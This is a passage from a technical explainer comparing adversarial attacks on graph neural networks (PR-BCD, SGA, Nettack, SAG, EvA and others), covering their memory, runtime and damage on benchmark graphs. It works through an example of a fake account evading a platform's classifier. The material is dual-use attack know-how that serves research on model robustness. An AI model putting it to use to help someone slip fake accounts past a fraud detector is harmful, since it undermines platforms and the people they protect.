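GR-BCD has a drawback: like other greedy attacks, it rarely reverses a flip. This matters little against a plain GCN. When Geisler and colleagues attacked models directly on Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the links, GR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy to 61.9% and PR-BCD lowered it to 63.5%. They also attacked a GCN that runs on a modified graph, in which each node links to the nodes that random walks from it reach most often. There, GR-BCD lowered accuracy to 70.3%, compared with 64.5% for PR-BCD, and with a budget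 of 25% the gap grew to nine percentage points. The derivatives at the start of the attack predict a flip's final effect less well on the modified graph than on the plain GCN, so an attack that can reverse earlier flips has an advantage there.

### What the sampled attacks cost

Both attacks need memory proportional to b, in addition to the memory for the GNN. The extra time is proportional to E·b for GR-BCD and E·b·log b for PR-BCD. The logarithm probably comes from sorting, since PyTorch Geometric sorts the block by probability each time before dropping pairs, and sorting b numbers takes time proportional to b log b. If Δ is a fixed share of the links and b is a fixed multiple of Δ, memory grows in proportion to the number of links.

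Geisler and colleagues measured these costs for PR-BCD against a GCN:

| Graph | Pairs in the block | Share of all pairs | GPU memory | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 1 million | 25% | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
| PubMed | 2.5 million | 1.3% | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
| arXiv | 10 million | 0.07% | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

A dense attack on arXiv would need about 1 TB, more than 200 times the 4.29 GB used by the block attack. But 4.29 GB is still about 430 bytes for each pair in the block, while a sparse entry takes only 20 bytes to store. This is probably because the GNN processes every pair in the block as an extra link and has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass. The arXiv block contains more than eight times as many pairs as the graph has links, so most of the GNN's computation during the attack is on candidate pairs.

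The paper gives two different runtimes for arXiv. At 1.55 seconds per epoch, the attack's 500 epochs take about 13 minutes. Elsewhere, Geisler and colleagues write that training the GCN for 500 epochs and then attacking it for 500 takes less than 2 minutes altogether, which allows at most 0.24 seconds per attack epoch. In a footnote, they call the slower figures "slightly more pessimistic" because those include preprocessing and postprocessing, although the difference is more than sixfold. They say that they will make the numbers consistent in a later version. The difference matters little for an attacker, because computing derivatives for every pair in all 500 epochs would take days at either rate. If time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, it would take about 2 days at the faster rate and 13 days at the slower one.

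Once the attack avoids the full matrix, the GNN's memory use becomes the limit. Training a three-layer GCN on Products takes about 30 GB, so the team switched from an 11 GB GPU to a 32 GB one. The attack also needs memory for the derivatives for the links. To reduce memory use, they used checkpointing, which discards some intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. This takes extra time but doesn't change the result. Products was the largest graph they attacked globally. On Papers100M, which has 111 million nodes, they attacked only one node at a time, using a different kind of GNN.

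### Spending the budget on the right nodes

The attacker can choose only from the sampled pairs, and the loss determines which nodes the flips target. The choice of loss matters more as graphs grow, because a small budget has to cover a huge number of nodes.

Let m be a node's margin, here the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the best wrong class, before the model converts scores to probabilities. The model is right when m is positive. With two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the tanh-margin loss, which Geisler and colleagues proposed for PR-BCD, is tanh(−m). The attack favours nodes whose loss rises quickly as their margin falls. For three example nodes, these are the rates:

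| Loss | Already wrong (m = −3) | Barely right (m = 0.2) | Confidently right (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy gains most from nodes that the model already misclassifies. When Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the links, the attack wasted much of the budget on such nodes. In some runs, accuracy fell during the first epochs and then climbed back almost to its original level, while cross-entropy kept rising.

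The Carlini-Wagner loss, which Xu and colleagues used for PGD, is zero once a node is misclassified, so it avoids that waste. But it gives the same weight to every correctly classified node, however confident the model is. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on nodes the model is confident about and changes none of their predictions.

The tanh margin is steepest at the decision boundary, where nodes are easiest to flip, and flattens on both sides. Just past the boundary, at m = −0.2, its slope is still 0.96, which helps prevent the oscillation that masked cross-entropy causes in PGD.

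The relative difference between the two losses is largest when the budget is small. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 1% of the links, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 81.5% with cross-entropy and to 79.7% with the tanh margin, so the tanh margin did two and a half times as much damage with the same number of flips. With a budget of 25%, accuracy fell to 61.8% with cross-entropy and 53.7% with the tanh margin. Against a few models designed to resist attacks, however, cross-entropy did slightly more damage.

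PyTorch Geometric now uses a different default loss for PR-BCD, taken from a later paper. It is the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. With two classes this equals tanh(−m/2), which is tanh(−m) stretched to twice the width. Its gradient is still largest for nodes near the decision boundary, but it shrinks more slowly for nodes classified with confidence.

### How much of the graph does the attack see?

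In their main experiments, Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD for 400 epochs with resampling and 100 epochs of fine-tuning. On arXiv, 400 blocks of 10 million pairs give 4 billion draws, which cover at most 28% of all pairs. The actual share is lower because the attack can keep up to half of each block and some pairs are drawn more than once. On Products, which has 3 trillion pairs, the same number of draws covers at most 0.13%.

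PR-BCD therefore leaves out most of the pairs rather than searching all of them more efficiently than PGD. Covering all the pairs in Products with blocks of this size would take about 300,000 blocks. With a fixed block size, that number grows with n², so full coverage would bring back the quadratic runtime.

The attack can still work because many pairs are about equally useful. In the fake-account example, A's operator needed two friends with a score of 0, but it didn't matter which two. If one pair in 10,000 on arXiv is worth flipping, each block contains about 1,000 of these pairs, and 400 blocks contain up to 400,000. A budget of 10% of the links allows only 116,624 flips.

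Products is more demanding because its budget is larger. It has about 62 million links, so a budget of 2% is about 1.2 million flips, and at least one sampled pair in 3,200 has to be useful for the attack to fill that budget. That seems plausible, because Metattack mostly added links between nodes of different classes, and in a graph with many classes most random pairs are of that kind. Sampling would fail if the damage depended on a few particular links, because 4 billion draws on Products have only about a one in 750 chance of including any given pair.

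This table shows how much both attacks and a random baseline called DICE lowered a GCN's accuracy with a budget of 10% of the links. DICE uses the true classes to add random links between classes and delete random links within them. The second column shows the largest number of times PR-BCD can draw an average pair.

| Graph | Draws per pair | No attack | DICE | GR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
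| Cora-ML | 101 | 82.7% | 80.9% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| PubMed | 5.1 | 78.1% | 75.1% | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| arXiv | 0.28 | 70.6% | 67.1% | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| Products | 0.0013 | 75.1% | 68.8% | 53.8% | 46.5% |

On Cora-ML, PR-BCD did slightly better than dense PGD, which reached 66.2%. This is good evidence that working in blocks doesn't weaken the attack, but not that skipping pairs is safe, because on Cora-ML PR-BCD considers nearly every pair many times. Only arXiv and Products test the effect of skipping pairs, and a dense attack on either would not fit in memory, so there is no full search to compare with. PR-BCD clearly finds far better flips than random choice, but how much damage it misses is unknown.

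Geisler and colleagues provide the best evidence on that question by varying the block size. On small graphs, PR-BCD matched PGD over a wide range of block sizes. On larger graphs, a smaller block made the attack weaker, but running it for more epochs could make up for this. An attacker who is short of memory can therefore use a smaller block and run the attack for longer, provided the block still exceeds the attack budget.

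GR-BCD is stronger than PR-BCD on the two small graphs but weaker on the two large ones. A likely reason is that GR-BCD has to use a fixed part of its budget on every block, however poor the pairs in that block are, whereas PR-BCD can keep good pairs and compare them with later ones. This difference matters less on a small graph, where the same pairs are sampled repeatedly.

The most striking result is on Products, where changing roughly 2% of the links pushed the GCN's accuracy below 60%, about the level of a neural network that uses only each product's own features. The links normally add about 15 percentage points, and the attack removed that benefit. The attacker in this experiment knows the model, the whole graph and the correct classes, and can link any two products.

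The flips that PR-BCD found for the GCN harmed PPRGo, a GNN designed for very large graphs, much less. PPRGo replaces the repeated layers with a single weighted average over the most relevant nodes. With a budget of 10%, the flips lowered its accuracy on Products from 75.7% to 67.2%, a loss of 8.5 points compared with 28.6 for the GCN. An attacker who has to guess the model could therefore do much less damage, although flips chosen for PPRGo might lower its accuracy further.

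The table is weak evidence that larger graphs are more fragile, because the comparison is uneven. Geisler and colleagues attacked only 29% of the nodes in arXiv but set the budget as a share of all its links. By their estimate, this gave the attacker about four times as much budget per attacked node as on the small graphs. They suggest that larger graphs are more fragile but leave a rigorous study to future work.

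PR-BCD is not guaranteed to come close to the best possible attack, so a model's accuracy under PR-BCD is an upper limit on its accuracy under a stronger attack. A model that loses little accuracy to PR-BCD may be robust, or the attack may have missed the node pairs where a change would do the most damage.

### Splitting or shrinking the graph

Another way to save GPU memory is to keep all the pairs but load only some at a time. *Scalable Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks with Alternating Direction Method* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this with an attack called SAG. It cuts the table of flip probabilities into M slices, each with n/M rows and all n columns, and updates one slice at a time with projected gradient steps. The other slices stay in the computer's main memory, which is usually larger than the GPU's.

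SAG also changes the nodes' features, which all the slices share. To update the slices separately, it gives each one its own copy of the features and adds a penalty when the copies differ, which pulls them together over many rounds. This is the alternating direction method in the paper's title. GPU memory is proportional to n²/M + n·F, where F is the number of features per node.

On PubMed, the largest graph tested, going from one slice to eight reduced GPU memory from 5.72 GB to 2.21 GB but raised the runtime from 33 to 95 minutes. The damage stayed about the same. If the runtime grows with n², as Geisler and colleagues report, the 42 minutes that SAG took with two slices would become about two days on arXiv and well over a year on Products. Storing the slices in main memory would take 24 TB for Products, at 4 bytes per pair of nodes.

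On PubMed, PR-BCD needed 0.89 GB of memory and took 0.32 seconds per epoch, or less than three minutes for 500 epochs. Both teams used the same type of GPU, but they measured different tasks, since SAG also changes features.

SAG did much less damage to a two-layer GCN than to a single-layer one. In a poisoning test with 5% of the links and small changes to the features, accuracy on PubMed fell from 77.5% to 36.3% for a single-layer GCN, the same depth as the model used to plan the attack. When Feng and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on the same altered graph, it reached 80%, compared with 85% on the clean graph. SAG also gives every slice an equal share of the budget, so it can't move flips from a slice with robust nodes to one with fragile nodes, as a global attack should.

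An attacker could instead coarsen the graph, merging groups of similar or closely linked nodes into single nodes, and run a dense attack on the smaller graph. Merging nodes in groups of ten leaves a hundredth as many pairs and would reduce arXiv to about 17,000 nodes, fewer than PubMed has, so a dense attack would need less than 20 GB. Products would need groups of about 125. Each derivative would then represent more than 15,000 possible links between two groups, and the attacker would still have to choose among them. Merging also averages away differences between nodes, so a fragile node in a group of robust ones would be hard to find, even though it is the easiest to flip.

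## How much cheaper is it to attack one account?

An attacker who wants a platform to stop flagging one fake account can change only that account's own links, which leaves n − 1 pairs to consider instead of about n²/2. That is 19,716 pairs instead of 194 million on PubMed, and 721 million instead of 2.6 × 10^17 on the Facebook network of 2011. Each change also takes less work to evaluate, because a single prediction usually depends on a small part of the graph.

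### What one prediction depends on

A two-layer GNN's prediction for a node depends only on nodes within two links of it. An attacker with one target can therefore delete the rest of the graph from memory and still get exactly the same prediction, as long as the program keeps each remaining node's original link count. The average PubMed paper has 4.5 links, so two layers reach roughly 20 (4.5²) of the 19,717 papers.

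Attacks that only delete links never require a search beyond this. Geisler and colleagues note that *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* scaled to a network of 2.5 million nodes in 2018 by attacking one node at a time and deleting at most one link per attack.

Adding links is harder because the new friend can be anyone and has friends of their own. In the earlier example with two rounds of averaging, account A ended with a score of 0.82. Suppose A befriends E, who scores 0 and has no other friends. A's first-layer average falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and E's is 0.45. The first-layer averages of A's old friends B and C stay at 0.85 and 0.80, because they depend on A's profile, not A's friends. A's final score is the average of these four numbers, 0.675.

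If E also has 98 other friends who all score 0, E's first-layer average is only 0.009 and A's final score drops to 0.56. The attacker therefore needs to know something about the friends of every candidate. But most of the old calculation still holds after the change, so an attack can save a lot of time by reusing it.

### Nettack: scoring every possible friend

Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, reuses old results in this way. Its surrogate, like Metattack's, is a linear two-layer GCN with a single weight matrix W. The product XW gives each node a short list of class scores and doesn't depend on the links, so the attack computes it once. The target's class scores are a weighted sum of these lists.

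For a target u and another node v, the weight is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}} \left( \frac{A_{uv}}{\tilde d_u} + \frac{A_{uv}}{\tilde d_v} + \sum_{w} \frac{A_{uw} A_{wv}}{\tilde d_w} \right)$$

Here d̃ is a node's number of links plus one, and the sum runs over the mutual friends w of u and v. A new link between two accounts changes only their own values of d̃, the entry of A for that pair, and the terms of the sum in which one of them is the mutual friend. Nettack subtracts the old terms and adds the new ones, so updating each weight takes the same short time regardless of the graph's size.

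The attack calculates the target's new class scores for each permitted change. It makes the change that most favours a wrong class over the original one, then repeats until it has used the budget. Its check on the distribution of links per node takes a short, constant time per change. Nettack can also change node features, which takes constant time per feature because the surrogate is linear in them.

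These scores are exact for the surrogate, whereas a gradient only estimates the effect of a flip. Nettack's errors come from the difference between the surrogate and the platform's model, and from choosing flips one at a time.

If the attacker can change the links of s accounts, Nettack's runtime is proportional to

$$\Delta \cdot s \cdot n \cdot d^2$$

because each of the Δ rounds scores up to n partners for each of the s accounts, and each score requires updating about d² weights. In a direct attack s is 1. On PubMed, that makes about 400,000 updates per round, compared with 389 million derivatives for a dense gradient. Memory is proportional to the number of links, since Nettack stores the graph sparsely.

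Nettack is still slow for an attack that has to run once per target. Li and colleagues measured 39.5 seconds per target on PubMed, with a budget equal to the target's number of links. It took 121 seconds when it could change only the links of the target's neighbours, because s was larger.

### SGA: gradients on a piece of the graph

Most of Nettack's time goes to scoring partners that it never chooses. Li and colleagues' attack from 2020, the Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA), avoids this by discarding nearly all of them at the start. It works as follows:

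1. Train a surrogate on the whole graph. SGA uses simplified graph convolution (SGC), which with two layers is the same linear model that Nettack uses.
2. Find the wrong class that the surrogate considers most likely for the target.
3. Cut out the subgraph of all nodes within two links of the target.
4. Among the nodes of that wrong class, find the Δ whose links to the target would have the largest derivatives, and add them to the subgraph as possible new friends.
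5. Compute the derivative for each existing link in the subgraph and each possible new one, and flip the link with the highest score. If this connects a new friend, add that friend's own links to the subgraph too.
6. Repeat step 5 until the budget runs out.

Steps 2 and 4 are shortcuts. The attack can't use a node from a third class, even if that node would do more damage, and it doesn't look for new candidates after the first flip. Keeping Δ candidates is enough to use the whole budget on new links, but they may no longer be the best candidates by the time the attack uses them.

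Li and colleagues also divide the surrogate's class scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities, because they found that the surrogate was so confident that the gradient vanished. This happens with cross-entropy, whose derivative approaches zero as the probability of the right class approaches 1. But SGA's loss is the difference between two log-probabilities, so the conversion to probabilities cancels out, and the gradient should vanish only when the computer rounds a probability to exactly 0 or 1. Dividing by 5 prevents the rounding but doesn't change which link ranks first.

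For a two-layer surrogate, the subgraph has about d² + Δ·s links, and SGA's runtime is proportional to

$$\Delta \cdot (d^2 + \Delta \cdot s) \cdot d^2$$

The number of nodes n doesn't appear. Dividing Nettack's runtime by SGA's, with the budget equal to the average number of links, gives a predicted speed-up of s·n/(d² + d·s). Citeseer, a citation network, has 2,110 papers with 3.5 links each, so the prediction for a direct attack is 2,110 / (12.25 + 3.5) = 134. Li and colleagues measured 0.722 seconds per target for Nettack and 0.006 for SGA, a speed-up of 120. That is close, but the other two graphs on which they could run both attacks fit less neatly:

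| Graph | Predicted speed-up | Nettack | SGA | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 134 | 0.722 s | 0.006 s | 120 |
| Cora | 120 | 1.151 s | 0.011 s | 105 |
| PubMed | 797 | 39.5 s | 0.020 s | 1,976 |

On PubMed, SGA's advantage was two and a half times the prediction. Formulas of this kind leave out constant factors, so the match on Citeseer is partly luck. They do correctly predict that the advantage grows with the number of nodes and shrinks as nodes have more links.

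The formula for SGA also leaves out step 4. PubMed has only three classes, so the attack must check about 6,600 possible friends to find the best few. Geisler and colleagues note that this search can cover a number of nodes proportional to n, although the attacker can do it in batches to save memory. The attacker also has to train the surrogate on the whole graph, which Li and colleagues exclude from their times. The computation for both the search and the training grows in proportion to the size of the graph, much more slowly than n², and the attacker can reuse one trained surrogate for any number of targets.

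### How much damage the cheaper attacks do

Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 random nodes on each graph, one at a time, and retrained the model on each altered graph. In the indirect attacks, the attacker could change only the links of the target's neighbours. These are the shares of targets that a GCN still classified correctly.

| Graph | No attack | Nettack, direct | SGA, direct | Nettack, indirect | SGA, indirect |
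|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| Cora | 83.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 56.4% | 56.2% |
| PubMed | 86.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 72.0% | 70.7% |
| Reddit | 93.6% | – | 5.4% | – | 83.6% |

SGA did slightly more damage than Nettack in every comparison here, so discarding candidates hardly weakened the attack on these graphs. SGA may have done better partly because, unlike Nettack, it doesn't have to preserve the distribution of links per node.

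Both attacks still work after the model is retrained, though neither takes retraining into account. For global poisoning, by contrast, Zügner and Günnemann found that an attack that ignored training barely worked. Changing a few links around one node probably has little effect on what the model learns from the rest of the graph, so the weights stay about the same and the damage to that node remains.

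Reddit, the largest graph tested, has 232,965 posts from the discussion site, 11.7 million links and an average of about 100 links per post. Storing it as a dense matrix would take 217 GB, so the dense version of GradArgmax ran out of memory. Li and colleagues couldn't complete Nettack either. SGA took 12.2 seconds per target and reduced accuracy on the targets from 93.8% to 1.2% for an SGC and from 93.6% to 5.4% for a GCN.

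The budget equalled the target's number of links, so the attacker made about 100 changes on average around a single post. The result is therefore consistent with the low success rates that Ngo and colleagues found for well-connected nodes, where an attacker with a few flips had to outweigh many honest links. The choice of links still mattered a great deal, since the same number of random changes left the GCN at 89.4%.

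Both target models on Reddit were also very similar to the surrogate. On PubMed, Li and colleagues tried the same flips on Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec's GraphSAGE, which samples a node's neighbours and keeps the node's own features separate from theirs. GraphSAGE still classified 30.6% of targets correctly, compared with 2.0% for the GCN. Li and colleagues didn't report results for GraphSAGE on Reddit.

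The attack was much weaker when it could not change the target's own links. On Reddit, the SGC kept an accuracy of 78.9% and the GCN 83.6%. The GCN's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on Citeseer, 27 on Cora, 16 on PubMed and 10 on Reddit, so the damage was smaller on graphs with more links per node. This is probably because the models average over neighbours. A neighbour with only three other links changes a lot when it gains a bad one, and it makes up a large part of the target's own average. Both effects are small when the target and its neighbours each have 100 links.

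Geisler and colleagues compared SGA with a local version of PR-BCD, which attacks the victim model directly and samples only pairs that include the target. The results suggest that SGA loses more by using a surrogate than by searching only part of the graph. On arXiv, with the model held fixed and a budget equal to a quarter of the target's links, SGA changed the predictions for 83% of targets when the victim was an SGC, and PR-BCD changed 91%. When the victim was a GCN, SGA changed 58% and PR-BCD 92%. With a budget equal to all the target's links, the difference on the GCN was small, with SGA at 98% and PR-BCD at 100%.

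### When the neighbourhood is most of the graph

SGA is fast only when the receptive field is small. Each extra layer multiplies the size of the field by about d, so on a well-connected graph it soon covers nearly everything. Facebook's users had about 190 friends each in 2011. At that rate, two layers would reach around 36,000 accounts, three layers 6.9 million, and four layers 1.3 billion, which is more than the 721 million accounts that existed. The real numbers differ because friends have many friends in common, but a four-layer model on such a network has no small neighbourhood to extract.

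Hubs, the nodes with far more links than average, make this happen sooner. Suppose one account in a hundred has 1,000 friends and the others have 10. The average is 19.9 friends, so d² gives an estimate of about 400 accounts two steps away. The average number of two-step routes from an account is actually about 10,100, 25 times as many, because half of all friendships lead to a hub.

SGA's memory use on Reddit shows the same effect. The whole graph takes 180 MB to store, and the average subgraph takes 14 MB, or 8% of that. If each link takes the same space, the subgraph has about 900,000 links, while the formula d² + Δ gives only 10,000. By comparison, a two-layer subgraph on PubMed takes only 4 KB. The attack on Reddit was still fast enough.

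Geisler and colleagues ran into this limit on Products, which has 2.4 million nodes with about 50 links each. SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB of GPU memory with three SGC steps, and typically more than 32 GB with four. This fits the rough count, since 50³ is 125,000 but 50⁴ is 6.3 million, more than the number of nodes. In the worst case, SGA's memory use grows with the number of links in the entire graph.

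PR-BCD has the same problem when it attacks one node of an ordinary GCN. The list of sampled pairs is short, but the GCN still has to compute representations for the target's neighbours, the candidates and the nodes around them. Geisler and colleagues could not run this local attack against a GCN on graphs larger than Products, so for those they needed a victim model without repeated layers.

### Replacing the layers with PageRank

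PPRGo first computes a score vector for each node from that node's features alone. It then takes a single weighted average of these vectors, which avoids repeated layers. The weights come from personalised PageRank, which measures how close other nodes are to a given starting node.

To see how it works, imagine a walk that starts at account A. At each account it stops with probability α, and otherwise it moves to a random friend of that account. The weight of another account is the probability that the walk stops there. In matrix form, with D as the diagonal matrix of the number of links per node, all these probabilities are

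$$\Pi = \alpha \left(I - (1-\alpha) D^{-1} A\right)^{-1}$$

Row t holds the weights for target t, which sum to 1. Most are tiny, so PPRGo keeps only the k largest in each row. A prediction therefore uses at most k nodes, however many hubs are nearby.

If α = 0.2 and A has only its two old friends, B and C, the walk stops at A with probability 0.56 and at B and C with probability 0.22 each. Their profile scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so A's weighted average is 0.83. A then adds a link to a well-established account E, and any walk that reaches E stops among accounts that score 0. The probability of stopping at A falls to 0.35, and the probabilities for B and C fall to 0.09 each. This lowers the average to 0.45, so a single link is enough to bring A below the threshold of 0.5.

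This example also shows the difficulty for an attacker, because one new link changed all of A's weights, including those of accounts not involved in the link. Recomputing the PageRank matrix for each candidate would be impractical, since inverting an n × n matrix takes time proportional to n³ with standard methods, and the result isn't sparse.

Geisler and colleagues avoid this with the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result in linear algebra that updates an inverse after a simple change to the original matrix. The change here is simple because new links from the target affect only one row, the probabilities of the walk's next step from t. Let w be the new row minus the old one. The target's new weights are

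$$\tilde\Pi_t = \Pi_t + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\Pi_{tt}}{\alpha - (1-\alpha)\, w\,\Pi_{:t}} \; w\,\Pi$$

where Π with the subscript :t is column t, the probabilities that walks from each node stop at the target. (The paper defines its version of w without the factor −(1 − α), which the derivation needs.) Mathematicians call this a rank-one update because the change to the matrix is the product of one column and one row.

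In the example, the next step from A used to lead to B or C with probability 1/2 each, and now leads to B, C or E with probability 1/3 each. So w is −1/6 for B and C, +1/3 for E, and zero for everyone else. The entry of wΠ for A is −0.148, and the fraction in front is 1.395. Their product, −0.21, lowers A's weight from 0.56 to 0.35, as before.

The update takes little computation because w is zero almost everywhere. Its only nonzero entries are for the target's existing friends and the b candidates in PR-BCD's block, and each of these has a row in Π with at most k stored weights. Multiplying w by Π therefore takes time and memory roughly proportional to b·k, regardless of n. This includes running the victim model, whereas the figures for PR-BCD on a GCN exclude the time and memory the GCN itself needs.

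The whole calculation is also differentiable, so PR-BCD can compute how each candidate link would change the loss without using a surrogate or restricting new friends to one class or neighbourhood. After the attack, Geisler and colleagues recomputed the PageRank weights on the altered graph and found that the approximation usually made a negligible difference.

The method handles links that change only the target's own row. This suits citation networks, where links have a direction, but a mutual friendship would also change the new friend's row and require a second update.

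These are the costs of attacking one node of PPRGo for 30 epochs, which Geisler and colleagues found sufficient on both graphs:

| Graph | Nodes | Block size | GPU memory | Time per epoch | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 2.4 million | 20,000 | 6.1 GB | 3.3 s | 1.6 minutes |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 2,500 | 2.8 GB | 14.8 s | 7.4 minutes |

Papers100M has 45 times as many nodes as Products, but attacking it used less memory because the block was one-eighth the size. The formula predicts time less accurately. An epoch took more than four times as long on Papers100M, even though the smaller block should have made it faster. These times include preprocessing and postprocessing, which may depend on the size of the graph. Without these steps, an epoch took less than 10 seconds, and the attack took under five minutes per target.

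As in the global attack, PR-BCD saves time by leaving out candidates. On Papers100M, 30 blocks of 2,500 contain at most 75,000 possible partners for the target, or 0.07% of all nodes. Trying all 111 million nodes at the same speed would take about 44,000 epochs, or a little over a week. That is slow but feasible for one target, whereas searching every pair in the graph would take tens of millions of times as long.

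Using the small sample, the attack succeeded against about 90% of targets on Papers100M with a budget of a quarter of the target's links, which is about four changes for an average paper with around 15 links. On Products, it also succeeded against about 90% of targets, with a budget of half the target's links. The exact percentages are uncertain because Geisler and colleagues tested only 40 targets at a time (the 10 that the model classified most confidently, the 10 least confidently and 20 at random). Their attacker knows the model's parameters and every link in the graph.

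## Do attacks without gradients do better for the same time and memory?

The attacks described so far rank possible changes with derivatives or, in Nettack's case, with exact scores on a simplified model. An attacker can also pick flips at random, or try sets of flips and keep the ones that work. Neither approach needs a number for every pair of accounts. Random flips take almost no computation but do little damage. Trial and error can do more damage than PR-BCD, but it requires running the model hundreds of thousands of times.

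### Random flips between classes

The simplest of these attacks is DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), the baseline that deletes random links within classes and adds random links between them. Waniek and others proposed it in 2018 as a way to hide people and communities in a social network. To add a link, the program draws a random pair of nodes, and draws again if both belong to the same class. With three classes of equal size, this takes 1.5 draws on average. DICE never runs the model, so its time and memory grow with the budget Δ, not with the size of the graph.

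In tests by Geisler and colleagues, DICE did 7% to 22% as much damage to a GCN as PR-BCD, depending on the graph. The gap is wider in the latest version of Akhondzadeh and colleagues' EvA paper, according to a third-party summary. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, DICE lowered a GCN's accuracy by half a percentage point, compared with 22.6 points for PR-BCD.

DICE adds the right kind of link, since most of Metattack's changes were also new links between classes. But it doesn't take into account which nodes have a predicted class that is easy to change, so it wastes changes on nodes that have many links or that the model classifies confidently. It also doesn't test whether a change worked. An attacker who drew many random sets of changes and kept the most damaging one would do better, and a genetic algorithm does this more efficiently.

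### The genetic algorithm of 2018

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* includes a genetic algorithm among its attacks. It keeps 100 candidate graphs, each with a few changed links, and scores each one by the attacked model's loss. For 10 rounds, it combines the best candidates to make new ones. A new candidate keeps the links that both parents share and a random selection of those that only one parent has. The algorithm then mutates some of the changed links by moving one end to another node.

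In the original experiments, the genetic algorithm was competitive with gradient attacks, although Akhondzadeh and colleagues write that it was not. One test allowed the attacker to delete a single link within two steps of the target. On PubMed, the genetic algorithm lowered a GCN's accuracy from 79.9% to 72.3%, and the gradient attack GradArgmax lowered it to 72.4%. Trying every permitted deletion gave 71.8%, so both were close to the best possible result. In another test, the model had to count the separate parts of a small graph, and the genetic algorithm did more damage than GradArgmax in all 12 settings. The researchers who ran these tests suggest that the gradients were too similar to rank the links, because the model combines all its nodes into one prediction.

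The single-deletion test was too easy to show which method was better, because an average PubMed paper has only a few dozen links within two steps, and 100 candidates over 10 rounds allow 1,000 trials. A global attack with hundreds of flips is much harder. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues re-ran the 2018 algorithm as a global attack on Cora-ML with a 10% budget, it lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 81.1% to 76.9%, while PR-BCD lowered it to 58.5%.

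### How EvA searches

EvA, short for evolutionary attack, keeps the general design of the 2018 algorithm but changes most of the parts. It stores each candidate as a list of the pairs to flip, and it works as follows:

1. Number all pairs of nodes, and draw 1,024 random lists of Δ pairs. Each pair must include at least one of the nodes under attack.
2. For each list, flip its pairs, run the GNN on the altered graph and record the accuracy on the attacked nodes. Lower is better.
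3. Keep the best lists. To replace the others, choose parents by tournament: draw two lists at random and take the more damaging one.
4. Cut two parents at the same 30 random positions, and join alternating pieces into a new list.
5. Replace each pair in the new list with a probability of 1%. The replacement must include an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 500 generations.

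Suppose Δ = 4 and the parents are the lists (12, 85, 40, 7) and (33, 61, 91, 60), where each number stands for a pair of accounts. Joining the first half of the first list to the second half of the second gives (12, 85, 91, 60), and a mutation might turn 60 into 18. The new list still has four entries, so EvA stays within the budget without the projection that PGD and PR-BCD need. If a list contains the same pair twice, it makes fewer than Δ flips.

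A search without gradients only compares candidates, so it can score an attack on many nodes by accuracy, even though accuracy has no useful derivative. With a single target, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so every unsuccessful candidate gets the same score. In that case EvA uses the tanh margin, as PR-BCD does.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the two main changes separately on a GCN on Cora-ML. These are its accuracies after the attack:

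| Attack | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 algorithm | 80.7% | 78.9% | 76.9% |
| With EvA's mutation | 78.5% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| With accuracy as the score | 75.1% | 54.0% | 48.3% |
| With both (EvA) | 74.8% | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| PR-BCD | 76.4% | 66.5% | 58.5% |

The score made the larger difference. The 2018 algorithm uses the model's loss, so it wastes flips on misclassified nodes, as gradient attacks with cross-entropy do. PR-BCD beats both versions that use this loss, and loses to both versions that use accuracy. Better mutation adds little with a small budget but 6 points with a 10% budget. (A separate comparison in the paper gives 68.8% for the 2018 algorithm with a 10% budget. That whole row matches the version with EvA's mutation, so it is probably mislabelled.)

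### How much more damage EvA does

Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained four kinds of GNN on part of each graph and attacked test nodes outside it. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP and GPRGNN first compute scores from each node's own features and then spread them along the links. With a budget of 5%, accuracy fell to these levels:

| Model | Cora-ML, PR-BCD | Cora-ML, EvA | PubMed, PR-BCD | PubMed, EvA | Citeseer, PR-BCD | Citeseer, EvA |
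|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.5% | 53.0% | 64.2% | 56.2% | 81.0% | 72.7% |
| GAT | 58.6% | 41.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% | 76.6% | 67.1% |
| APPNP | 68.8% | 56.5% | 65.1% | 57.1% | 81.8% | 74.3% |
| GPRGNN | 64.8% | 51.5% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 82.0% | 73.5% |

EvA did more damage in every one of the 72 comparisons across these graphs and models and six budgets. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an average extra drop of about 11 points over the best earlier attack, and the 72 comparisons with PR-BCD average 10.4. But the average hides a large effect of the budget. These are EvA's extra drops in percentage points, averaged over the four models:

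| Budget | Cora-ML | PubMed | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 19.7 | 10.9 | 15.5 |
| 20% | 15.8 | 5.9 | 23.2 |

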